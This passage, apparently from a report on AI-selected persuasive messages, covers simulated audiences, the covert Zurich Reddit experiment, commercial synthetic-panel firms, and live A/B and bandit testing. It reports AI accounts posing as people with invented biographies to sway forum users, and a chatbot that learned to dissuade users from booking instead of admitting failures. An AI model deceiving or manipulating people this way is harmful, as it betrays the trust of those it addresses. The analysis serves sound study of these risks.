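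Filters can also have side effects. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the chatbot's training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning their travel plans.

For best-of-N selection, Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement with the user from each candidate's score. The effectiveness of such a penalty depends on the detector. In the charity example, where selection from sixteen drafts doubled the share of false messages from 10% to 20%, a filter that caught half of the false drafts would reduce the share to about 11%, and the remaining false messages would be ones the filter could not recognise.

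None of these experiments measured how much a penalty reduces a message's persuasiveness to real readers. The reduction may be smaller than it was with the simulated juror. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, the model became no more persuasive to people, so a charity might lose few donations by rejecting every draft with a claim it can't verify.

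## Messages selected by AI on a real forum and in commercial use

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested the whole procedure on Reddit users who did not know they were in an experiment. For each of about a thousand posts, a program wrote sixteen replies, a language model chose one, and an account posing as a person posted it. The readers were real and unpaid, so the study avoids the main weakness of work on simulated audiences, but it doesn't show how much choosing among the replies helped.

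The forum was r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members and is the source of the Reddit replies that Labruna and colleagues used. Posters give a symbol called a delta to replies that changed their view, and the researchers counted each delta as a success.

### Sixteen replies to every post

The researchers left their names off their preliminary report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their program skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three groups. In the generic group, the language model writing the reply received only the post. In the personalised group, it also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. In the community group, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had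 earned deltas.

A judge model then compared the sixteen candidates in a knockout tournament. The report describes the model only as a judge, so it is unclear whether it simulated the poster's reaction. A researcher checked that each comment was harmless, and the program waited ten minutes to three hours before replying.

| Group | Writer | Success rate | 95% interval | Regular commenters it outperformed |
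|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% |
| Generic | The same three models | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% |
| Community style | GPT-4o trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% |
| Human comments | People | 2.7% | 2–3% | – |

Regular commenters are people who wrote at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. The program replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

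### Why the gain from selection is missing

All three groups received the winner of a knockout, and none received a randomly chosen draft for comparison. The generic group's 16.8% could therefore come from a strong writer whose drafts would all have done about equally well, or from a weaker writer and a judge that was good at picking the better drafts.

Suppose the sixteen drafts' chances of earning a delta have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the judge's ranking accuracy, ρ, is 0.3. Choosing the judge's top draft then raises the success rate by 2.7 points, and a random draft would have succeeded about 14% of the time. If ρ is instead zero, a random draft would have done as well as the winner. Even with a random-draft group, the researchers would have struggled to tell these cases apart, because each group would need more than 3,000 posts for a 2.7-point gain to be three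 times its standard error.

The discarded posts, which make up 55% of the total, add more uncertainty because posters who leave their posts up may be more open to persuasion than those who don't. If the three groups were about equal in size, the retained posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the discarded posts produced none, the success rate over all 1,061 posts would then be 6.6%, more than twice the human rate.

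The truth is probably less extreme. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas in all. If the other 67 came from the 583 discarded posts, those posts had a success rate of about 11%. But the experiment was still running when the researchers wrote their report, so some of the 67 may belong to later posts.

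The comparison with people is observational. The researchers assigned the AI's posts at random, but human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. As a precaution, the researchers counted only human comments that replied directly to a post, which the forum requires to challenge the poster's view. They also found that quick replies did not explain the AI's advantage. In a more demanding comparison with experts, regular commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas, the generic group outperformed 96.5% of them, although experts also chose their posts.

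The AI accounts also made up life stories. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, another claimed to have been a surrogate mother, and others posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans. An honest human commenter can't use a false biography, so part of the AI's advantage over people may have come from lying. The knockout may have made such lies more common, because a judge selecting for persuasiveness could easily pick a draft with a moving personal story. To check this, researchers would need the fifteen losing drafts for each post.

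The Decoder suggests that the invented identities were part of the personalised condition. If only that condition used them, they added little, since the generic group succeeded almost as often. The 1.2-point difference between the groups is much smaller than its standard error of about 4 points, so the study also found no clear benefit from knowing the poster's age, politics and other characteristics.

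### The same knockout with a weaker writer

The community group is the most informative about selection. It had the same number of candidates and the same kind of knockout as the generic group, but succeeded only a little more than half as often. The 7.8-point difference is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

This suggests that the writer mattered a great deal. For selection by a judge with a ρ of 0.4 to add 7.8 points, the drafts' chances of success would need a standard deviation of 11 points, which would be very wide for replies that succeed 17% of the time on average.

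Training on past winners may have taught GPT-4o to sound like a Reddit user without improving its arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues similarly gained almost nothing from fine-tuning on successful conversations. The generic group may also have done better partly because its drafts came from three models, which gave the judge more variety and a chance to favour the best model. The study had no group that used ordinary GPT-4o alone, so its results can't separate these explanations.

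### Moderators, Reddit and the university

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after collecting their data. The moderators informed members on 26 April 2025 and called the experiment unauthorised. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone.

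Besides objecting to the missing permission, they considered it invasive to collect users' personal details and aim messages at them, and said the researchers had moved towards personalisation without another ethical review. The Decoder also reports that the instructions to the AI falsely claimed that users had given informed consent and donated their data. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people, a kind of harm that counting deltas does not measure.

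Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025). Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the study was morally and legally wrong. Reddit removed the accounts and their comments. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* covered the company's legal response.

The university at first defended the project. Its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and declined the moderators' request to block publication. Retraction Watch later learned that the ethics committee had made recommendations the researchers did not follow. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the university then promised a stricter review process, in which researchers would coordinate with online communities beforehand.

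The researchers soon issued a fuller apology, said they would no longer publish their results and permanently ended their use of the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The success rates therefore come only from an extended abstract, and other researchers cannot check them against the data or compare the selected drafts with the rejected ones.

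### Companies that sell simulated audiences

Several companies now sell the scoring step, and at least one sells the whole procedure. The London company Artificial Societies, founded in 2024, built Reach, which simulates a customer's own followers on LinkedIn. Reach writes 100 variants of a post in the customer's style and tests them alongside the original, and the customer can then borrow the best ideas and test again, according to a copy of its launch text, hunted.space's *Test content in a simulation of your own LinkedIn audience*. A later product writes ten variations of a message in each simulation, according to Research Live's *AI startup Artificial Societies launches research simulation*.

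In Y Combinator's *Artificial Societies simulate high value audiences*, the founders say they also used the method to raise their own first investment, by simulating 1,000 venture capitalists. Nobody knows whether they would have raised the money without it.

Simile, founded in Palo Alto by Stanford researchers, builds "agentic twins", simulated consumers that businesses can survey. It raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. In autumn 2025, the pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of these twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Averaging over that many twins does not remove errors that they all share.

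Simile also lets executives rehearse for questions from financial analysts. Its chief executive says it can predict about 80% of the questions, according to Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026). Analysts ask about sales and profits every quarter, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the share of questions an experienced finance director could predict.

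Three teenagers founded Aaru in March 2024. The company creates thousands of simulated people, each with an age, an income and a postcode, and surveys them instead of real people. *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) lists EY, McDonald's and Bayer among Aaru's clients. Investors valued the company at up to $1 billion in December 2025, when its yearly revenue was below $10 million.

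### What the accuracy figures measure

| Company | Claimed accuracy | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Aaru | Median correlation of 0.90 with a survey of 3,600 people, across 53 questions | EY, a partner of Aaru |
| Simile | 85–99% | Simile |
| Artificial Societies | 93% response consistency and 86% distribution accuracy, against 1,000 surveys | Artificial Societies |
| Artificial Societies (Reach) | Twice as accurate as ChatGPT at predicting how a post performs | Artificial Societies |

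Aaru's figure and the survey figures for Artificial Societies appear on a sales page by Artificial Societies. The company notes there that EY's result is not independent peer review. The figures in the table give customers no independent evidence of accuracy for any of the three companies.

The survey figures are also a poor guide to how well a simulation ranks sixteen similar messages. The claim for Reach is more relevant, but its meaning is unclear. It probably doesn't refer to the share of pairs ranked correctly. GPT-4o picked the more popular of two tweets at least 57% of the time in the tests by Singh and colleagues, and twice that is more than 100%.

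Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh argues that simulations can be more accurate than surveys, because people misreport what they will do. In EY's survey, 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh puts the real figure at 20% to 30%, and the figure in Aaru's simulation was about 40%. *AI polls are fake polls* (2026), an article on Nate Silver's website, points out that Aaru made no prediction in advance. It is also hard to credit a simulation both for matching a survey and for differing from it, unless someone knows the true answer to each question.

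Election results offer an outside check on Aaru's simulations, though not on how well they rank messages. According to the same article, on the day before the 2024 American presidential election Aaru had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. Three days before the vote, its overall forecast had given her a 50.5% chance of winning, close to the 48.2% from Silver's own model, so one election is little evidence of which was better. Roytburg reports a later success, a simulation of New York City's mayoral election that came within 2,000 votes of the final count.

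Electric Twin, a British competitor, took part in a study that compared a simulated audience with human panels. Its co-founder Ben Warner told CMOtech UK that the study had independent oversight and that the simulated audience gave results consistent with the panels on most of what it tested. Warner has an interest in the outcome, but he recommends the method only for exploratory research. The polling company Gallup, which uses Simile's platform, says it will consider broader uses only if the evidence supports them.

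A better test could follow Aaru's sales method, in which prospective clients hand over an old survey and Aaru reruns it without seeing the results. A charity could take sixteen old fundraising messages that it has already tested live and ask Aaru to rank them without seeing how they did. Repeating this with enough sets of messages would give an estimate of ρ, provided the results had never been public.

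### Political campaigns

There is little evidence that campaigns choose messages this way. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster quoted in *AI polls are fake polls*, has seen presentations of early experiments, but says that "if it's being used in a campaign, people are keeping it incredibly quiet". According to the article, Republicans may be more willing to use it.

Hagner has also heard that the simulated voters in these experiments would not be as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. A campaign that used them to compare drafts might therefore underrate an attack on an opponent and overrate a friendly message.

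The trade-press article *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026) cites a comparison of simulated answers with the American National Election Studies. Of the statistical relationships that researchers estimated from the simulated answers, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of these pointed in the opposite direction. A campaign that picks a separate message for each group of voters depends on such relationships. The results also changed after an update to the language model, so a campaign's ranking of its drafts could change even if voters' opinions stayed the same.

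Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, has worked with colleagues on guidelines for parties considering simulated focus groups. He told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that a party should not use them to find out how voters understand politics, or for a decision as serious as entering an alliance. Testing a message can be acceptable if the stakes are low and the simulation is close enough to real voters. The stakes would usually be low when choosing among sixteen versions of a fundraising text. A close simulation is harder to achieve because language models, Novelli finds, imitate average people well but unusual people badly.

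Campaigns openly use AI to talk to real voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that hold conversations by text message for some campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections. The campaign supplies its speeches, press releases and website, and the vendor instructs the chatbot how to use them. This process doesn't require simulated voters. One Democratic firm, Vector Political, says it has sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. If selecting messages with AI helps such a campaign, it may help most with the opening text, since few people reply to it.

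### Fraud and influence operations

Records of frauds or influence operations that tested their messages on simulated targets are not readily found. In the documented cases, the operators used AI to write. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. One network looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them through social media posts about golf. The fraudsters chose their audience and topic carefully, but this kind of targeting does not require a scorer.

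OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation that had ChatGPT write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted them on X. CyberScoop covered a much larger operation that used hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts against critics of the Chinese government. An organisation of that size could easily write and score many drafts of each post.

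The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody does it. OpenAI can observe only what people do with its own models, and the operation that CyberScoop covered also used Chinese models that run locally. Readers may not notice either. The Zurich researchers report that during four months of posting, no forum member said they suspected that AI had written the comments. In an interview for Alabama Public Radio's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI*, the journalist Tom Bartlett doubts that anyone would have known about the experiment if the researchers had not disclosed it.

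## What live A/B and bandit tests on platforms achieve

The Zurich program posted only the winner of each sixteen-reply knockout, so nobody learned how real readers would have responded to the other fifteen. In an A/B test, every version goes to some real readers. Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 such tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

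### How an A/B test works

Suppose the charity wants to know whether a new opening line in its email gets more people to click through to the donation page. It decides on the smallest improvement worth finding, which determines how many people it needs. It randomly splits that many people into two groups and sends one group the old line and the other the new one over the same period. News and paydays affect both groups alike, so only the new line or chance can explain a difference. The charity then compares the click rates and sends the better version to the rest of its list.

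An organization running a live test should fix its length beforehand. If it checks the results every day and stops as soon as one version is significantly ahead, chance will produce a winner far more often than the usual 5%. It should also check the group sizes. When the Wikimedia Foundation tested rounded corners on its donation box, the new design appeared to do 15% worse. An outside statistician noticed that the groups were unequal in size, because of a bug in how the software assigned people or recorded the data.

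Kohavi and colleagues give the usual rule for the size of a test:

people per version ≈ 16 × variance ÷ (difference)²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the extra 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The factor of 2 accounts for random error in both groups' results.

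A person either clicks or doesn't, so the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the click rate. At a rate of 2.0%, it is 0.0196. Detecting a rise to 2.1%, a difference of 0.001, takes 16 × 0.0196 ÷ 0.000001 people, or about 314,000 per version. Detecting a rise to 2.2% takes a quarter as many, about 78,000. If the charity tested all sixteen drafts on 314,000 people each, it would need about 5 million.

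### Bandit tests

During an ordinary A/B test, half the readers get the weaker version. A bandit test reduces that share by sending more readers to whichever version is doing better. Thompson sampling, a common way to do this, keeps a probability distribution over each version's possible click rates. For each reader, the program draws one click rate at random from each distribution and shows the version with the higher draw.

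Suppose 3 of 100 readers clicked headline A and 1 of 100 clicked headline B. If the program started with every click rate equally likely, its distributions are now Beta(4, 98) for A and Beta(2, 100) for B. The first number is the clicks plus one, and the second is the readers who didn't click plus one. The averages are 3.9% for A and 2.0% for B, but the distributions overlap a lot.

For the next reader, the program might draw 3.1% for A and 3.6% for B, so it shows B. The reader doesn't click, and B's distribution becomes Beta(2, 101), which has a slightly lower average. For the reader after that, it might draw 4.4% for A and 1.2% for B, so it shows A. At this stage, A has the higher draw about 82% of the time. If both headlines kept the same click rates until each had 1,000 readers, A would have the higher draw more than 99% of the time, and readers would almost never see B.

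Another method, the upper confidence bound, adds to each headline's click rate a bonus that shrinks as more readers see the headline, much like the rule in Yu and colleagues' tree search. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) explain in *LOLA* that bandits suit news sites because articles go stale within a day or two. Yahoo News and The New York Times have both used them. But with few readers, a bandit can settle on the wrong headline after early bad luck. An A/B test also measures the difference between versions more cleanly.

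### Few ideas work

Kohavi and colleagues have reviewed thousands of tests at large companies. They report that changes typically improve the measured result by less than 1% in relative terms, and rarely by more than 2% or 3%. They also collected these published figures:

| Company | Tests | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Bing | Thousands | Rarely over 0.3% |
| Airbnb search | 250 in 18 months | 6% in total, 0.3% for an average success |
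| Analytics Toolkit's users | 1,001 | Median 0.1%, mean 2.1% |

Airbnb had about twenty successes, or 8% of its tests, if each added 0.3% and together they added 6%. Kohavi and colleagues cite a median success rate of 10% across several organisations, taken from *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022). Optimizely, which sells testing software, reports about 12%. GrowthBook, another vendor, lists 10% for Netflix and Booking.com, 15% for Bing and 33% for Microsoft more generally in its guide *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth*. GrowthBook attributes Microsoft's higher rate to the work its staff did to choose and refine ideas before testing them.

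Because few ideas work, false positives make up a large share of the apparent winners. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas really work and tests detect 80 of them. Of the other 900, 2.5%, or about 22, will show a significant improvement by chance. About 22% of the apparent winners therefore do nothing.

A few ideas bring much larger gains. One change at Bing raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, though nobody had recognised its value before the test. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues work out how a company should test when such successes are possible. It should run a few large tests if most of the gain comes from typical ideas, but many small tests if most of it comes from rare, very large successes, because a very large effect is visible even in a small sample. The distribution of effects in their Bing data had extremely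 fat tails.

A company that looks only for large effects can run more tests with the same number of people. Under the sample-size rule, a test that can detect a 5% relative rise from a click rate of 2.0% needs about 627,000 people across two versions. That is enough people for sixteen separate tests that can each detect a 20% rise.

Bing's tests compared changes to a search engine, however, and sixteen replies to the same donor may contain no such rare success.

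### The winner's curse

A small test can make a tiny effect look large. In 2023 Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons and other elements raised the click rate from 7.2% to 11.2%, an increase of 55%, in a test with 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large websites with 7.1 million users in total. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

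With about 460 visits per version, only an observed increase of roughly 46% or more could have been statistically significant. If the true effect was small, any significant increase would have greatly exaggerated it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, which is closely related to the optimizer's curse. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that, for a true increase of 2%, a significant result from a test of this size would exaggerate the effect by a factor of about 28 on average.

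The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new readers. The second result is unbiased, as long as the tester reports it even if it is unfavourable.

### Headlines at Upworthy

Upworthy, an American media company, tested several headlines or images for each article it published. Its archive covers 32,487 tests between January 2013 and April 2015. Ye and colleagues used the 17,681 tests that compared headlines. These tests include 77,245 headlines, 277 million views and 3.7 million clicks.

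Some headlines got much higher click rates than others for the same article. One about New York's last chance to save its water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 views, or 0.6%. Another, which presented Yoko Ono as the state's only defence against gas fracking, got 34 clicks from 2,734 views, or 1.2%. Such a large difference would be extraordinary in a test of a new button design.

However, most of these tests were too small to measure typical differences. The average headline had about 3,600 views and a click rate of 1.35%. By the sample-size rule, a test of that size can reliably detect only increases of about 57% or more. Even if an article had four equally good headlines, luck alone would put the apparent winner about 15% above their average.

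Ye and colleagues showed survey participants pairs of headlines whose click rates differed significantly, and the participants did no better than chance at picking the one with the higher rate. GPT-4 picked the best headline in a test 38% to 40% of the time. Llama-3-8B, trained on 12,376 of the tests, reached 46.9%, and a version of GPT-4o trained on the same tests reached 48.8%.

The researchers say random guessing would score 33%, but the numbers of headlines in their tests suggest about 25%, which would make the models' advantage larger. As with the Reddit replies, chance rules out a perfect score. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict better.

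### Giving a bandit a head start

A bandit normally starts by treating all headlines as equally good, so it shows weak ones to many early readers. Ye and colleagues' system, LOLA, starts from the trained Llama model's predictions instead. It treats each prediction as if it were data from imaginary readers who had already seen the headline.

Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 2% and the system treats this as 1,000 imaginary readers with 20 clicks. If the first 500 real readers click 5 times, the combined estimate is 25 clicks from 1,500 readers, or 1.7%. After 10,000 real readers and 100 clicks, the estimate is 1.1%, close to the observed 1.0%. The researchers chose the number of imaginary readers by trying different values on a separate tenth of the tests.

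A badly overrated headline could still receive readers for a long time. To prevent this, LOLA calculates two upper confidence bounds for each headline, one with the imaginary readers and one without, and uses the smaller as the headline's score. It then shows the headline with the highest score.

Ye and colleagues compared LOLA with three alternatives in simulations based on the archived tests. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA obtained.

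| Alternative | Few readers | Many readers |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test, then the winner for everyone else | 8–9% | 4–5% |
| Bandit without predictions | 6–7% | 2–3% |
| Model's favourite headline, with no test | Little difference | 4–5% |

Compared with the ordinary bandit, adding predictions helps most when there are few readers, because a bandit with many readers soon learns from real clicks which headlines are weak. The gains are less certain than live results would be, because the simulations use a constant click rate for each headline. The archived rates also vary more than the true rates, which may exaggerate the value of finding the best headline.

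### Meta's model trained on clicks

Meta trained a language model on real clicks and tested it with live users. When an advertiser on Facebook enters a text, Meta's software suggests variations. The advertiser can choose up to five versions, and Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often.

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model called AdLlama to write these variations. They first collected pairs of past adverts with different texts but the same image, title and target audience. They then trained a reward model on these pairs to predict which text got the higher click rate. They also tried a model that predicted each text's click rate separately, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

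They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to write texts that the reward model scored highly. The training tended to make the texts too long, so they added a length penalty. A sender who picks drafts with a reward model may need a similar penalty.

A ten-week A/B test with 34,849 American advertisers ran from February to April 2024. Half got AdLlama, and the others got a model trained only to imitate a curated set of adverts. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative difference of 6.7% (p = 0.03).

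The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be much smaller than the estimate. Given the test's standard error, a measured increase had to be at least 6% to be statistically significant. If the true increase was 3%, for example, any statistically significant increase the test measured would have been at least twice the true one.

The comparison also does not show whether AdLlama writes better than people, because both groups used a language model. It does not isolate the effect of better wording either, because advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average instead of 16.8), which gave the delivery system more to choose from. The reward model was used to train AdLlama in advance, not to pick each text, so the 6.7% does not measure the gain from selection. Still, the comparison shows that a scorer trained on real reactions can increase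 clicks by real readers.

Jiang and colleagues randomised the advertisers, which avoids a problem with the comparisons that advertising platforms offer. Kohavi and colleagues explain that Google Ads aims each advert at people likely to click on it, so two versions reach different kinds of people. In another part of the study of rounded corners, Google showed the rounded advert 65,495 times and the sharp-cornered one 83,331 times, although the researchers had planned an even split. If the charity compares two adverts this way, it may learn only which one Google showed to a better audience.

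### Why clicks are a poor measure of persuasion

Upworthy's readers saw only a headline, and sometimes a picture, before they clicked, so their clicks measure interest in an article they had not yet read. One headline offered a cartoon to anyone who knew a person afraid of gay people, and it had a click rate of 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for the alternative. Many of those who clicked probably already thought the fear was silly, and the archive does not show whether the cartoon changed anyone's mind.

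Selecting for clicks can favour the less persuasive message. Suppose message A gets 300 clicks from 10,000 readers and changes the minds of 1% of those who click, while message B gets 200 clicks and changes the minds of 5%. A would win an A/B test on clicks, although it changes 3 minds and B changes 10. A short message can also persuade people who never click, and a test based on clicks would miss them.

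Platforms use clicks because they are plentiful and cost nothing extra to record. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers' real goal is purchases, but purchases are so rare that the data are much noisier. If one click in twenty leads to a purchase, a 2% click rate means a 0.1% purchase rate. Detecting a 5% increase in purchases then takes about 6.4 million people per version, twenty times as many as for clicks.

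### Campaigns that test adverts on voters

To measure beliefs, a campaign has to ask people what they think. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran before choosing their adverts. About 500,000 people surveyed by the company Swayable watched either one of 617 video adverts or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for a candidate. Although these tests took place in surveys, they measured the reactions of real voters during real campaigns.

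Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the archive contains every experiment that met the study's criteria, so nobody could leave out disappointing results.

The table gives the effects in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. The spreads are estimates of how much the true effects vary, after removing the variation from sampling error.

| Elections | Average effect | Spread across all adverts | Spread within one experiment |
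|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The last column gives estimates of σ, the spread in the gain formula, for professionally made adverts. All three are below the 2 points used in the earlier hypothetical campaign. With σ at 0.33, choosing from sixteen adverts with a perfect scorer would gain about 0.6 points, and a scorer with a ranking accuracy, ρ, of 0.4 would gain about 0.2. With σ at 1.26, the gains would be 2.2 and 0.9 points. The middle estimate is uncertain and could be zero. The spread may be larger or smaller for replies in a conversation than for video adverts.

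General rules about persuasion were little help in finding the best adverts. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants record each advert's features, such as its tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. Features that were associated with larger effects in one set of elections usually weren't in another. Campaigns therefore have good reason to test each new set of adverts.

The researchers estimated the value of testing by simulating campaigns that produced several adverts, tested them and spent the rest of their money showing the winner. They assumed that an advert costs $15,000 to make, each survey participant costs $2.50, and ordinary advertising wins one net vote for every $200. The best plan was to spend roughly 10% to 13% of the budget on experiments. For a $5 million campaign, twenty adverts and 100,000 survey participants would cost $550,000, or 11% of the budget.

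| Budget | Votes without testing | Extra votes from testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% |

A larger campaign gains more from testing because it can afford to test more adverts on more people, then show the winner to a much bigger audience. Testing could therefore increase the advantage of well-funded candidates.

These gains depend on the assumption that differences between adverts' effects shrink in the same proportion as the average effect when the adverts move from a survey to real life. This is a large extrapolation, as the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* confirm that the article's appendix puts survey effects at about 100 times those in the field. A direct test would require measuring the effects of many adverts on actual voters, and Hewitt and colleagues know of none. They do cite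 research in which the messages that worked best in surveys also tended to work best on behaviour. But some adverts may lose their effect faster than others, which a survey taken immediately after the video cannot detect.

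## How search on simulated users differs from platform A/B testing

A charity with thirty possible openings for an email can send each one to part of its mailing list or show all thirty to simulated donors.

| | Live A/B test | Search on simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more candidate | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of readers | From under a cent to about two dollars of computing |
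| Time | Usually days or weeks | Seconds to hours |
| Versions compared | Usually a handful (about four at Upworthy) | Dozens or thousands |
| Who can do it | Organisations with a large audience | Anyone who can pay for a language model |
| Choice for one person and one turn | No | Yes |
| Real readers who get a losing version | Most of those in the test | None |
| Error that remains | Random error, which shrinks with more readers | Bias, which more simulated users do not reduce |

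### What thirty candidates cost

Comparing all pairs of thirty drafts three times, as Liu and colleagues did, takes 1,305 calls to the model. Each call might contain 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input, enough for a description of the donor, the conversation so far and two drafts. The output, a verdict on the two drafts, might take 100 tokens.

Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs 50% or more* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, a low-end OpenAI model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) lists the same price for November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40.

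| Model | 1,305 short verdicts | With 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.85 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $3.92 | $16.97 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | $67.86 |

Providers usually bill a model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before answering, as output. Fable 5.2 always reasons, so it has no price for short verdicts without reasoning. Writing the thirty drafts would add less than $2 with any of the three models. Liu and colleagues paid about $15 for the same number of comparisons in 2023.

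Personal messages multiply these costs, because the charity has to repeat the search for every donor. For a million donors, comparing all the pairs with Luna would cost about $200,000, while writing thirty drafts for each donor and rating each once would cost about $13,500.

A live test of thirty versions needs about 2.4 million readers to confirm a rise in the click rate from 2.0% to 2.2%, and 9.4 million to confirm a rise to 2.1%. Few charities have that many addresses. But comparing the methods only on audience size makes simulation look better than it is, because a live test measures what real readers do, while a simulation only predicts it.

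### Noise and bias

In a live test, chance is the main source of error:

measured effect = true effect + random error

The random error averages zero. Its typical size is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of individual readers' reactions and n is the number of readers, so four times as many readers halve it. A simulation has an extra term:

simulated effect = true effect + bias + random error

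Adding simulated users reduces only the random error. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with a true rate of 40% and a simulated rate of 60%. If these are the shares of real and simulated donors who give, 100 simulated donors produce an estimate of about 60%, plus or minus 10 points. With 10,000, the margin shrinks to 1 point, which makes the estimate look far more reliable even though it is still about 20 points too high.

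Huang and colleagues therefore limit the number of simulated answers. They take questions that real people have already answered and find the largest simulated sample whose margin of error still usually includes the human result. From this they estimate how many real respondents a model is worth. GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on social opinion questions, but none of the eight models tested was worth much more than 20 on school mathematics questions. Newer models may be worth more.

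A simulated panel can be biased because it has the wrong mix of people or because its simulated people react differently from real ones. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) explains that these biases need different corrections. If a panel contains too many young city-dwellers, a company can give them less weight. If the simulated city-dwellers are also keener to buy than real ones, reweighting will not correct their answers, and the company needs data from real customers to do so. Good overall agreement can hide such errors. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which simulated and human answers correlated at 0.90 or more overall but at only about 0.02 among political independents.

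Random assignment can also fail to keep the groups comparable in a simulated experiment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) finds that changing what a simulated person sees can change who the model simulates. Suppose the charity describes a donor only as a woman of 45. The model might simulate a mother of three when the appeal is about refugee children, and a wealthy investor when it is about tax relief. The charity would then be comparing two donors as well as two messages. It can check for this by asking the simulated donor about something the message could not have changed, such as how many children she has. Specifying the relevant facts about her beforehand reduces the problem.

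Only the part of the bias that varies between drafts affects their ranking. If that part has a standard deviation of b and is unrelated to the real effects, even an unlimited number of simulated users cannot raise the ranking accuracy, ρ, above

ρ = σ / √(σ² + b²)

where σ is the spread of the real effects. In a live test, s²/n takes the place of b², and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The two methods rank equally well when n = s²/b².

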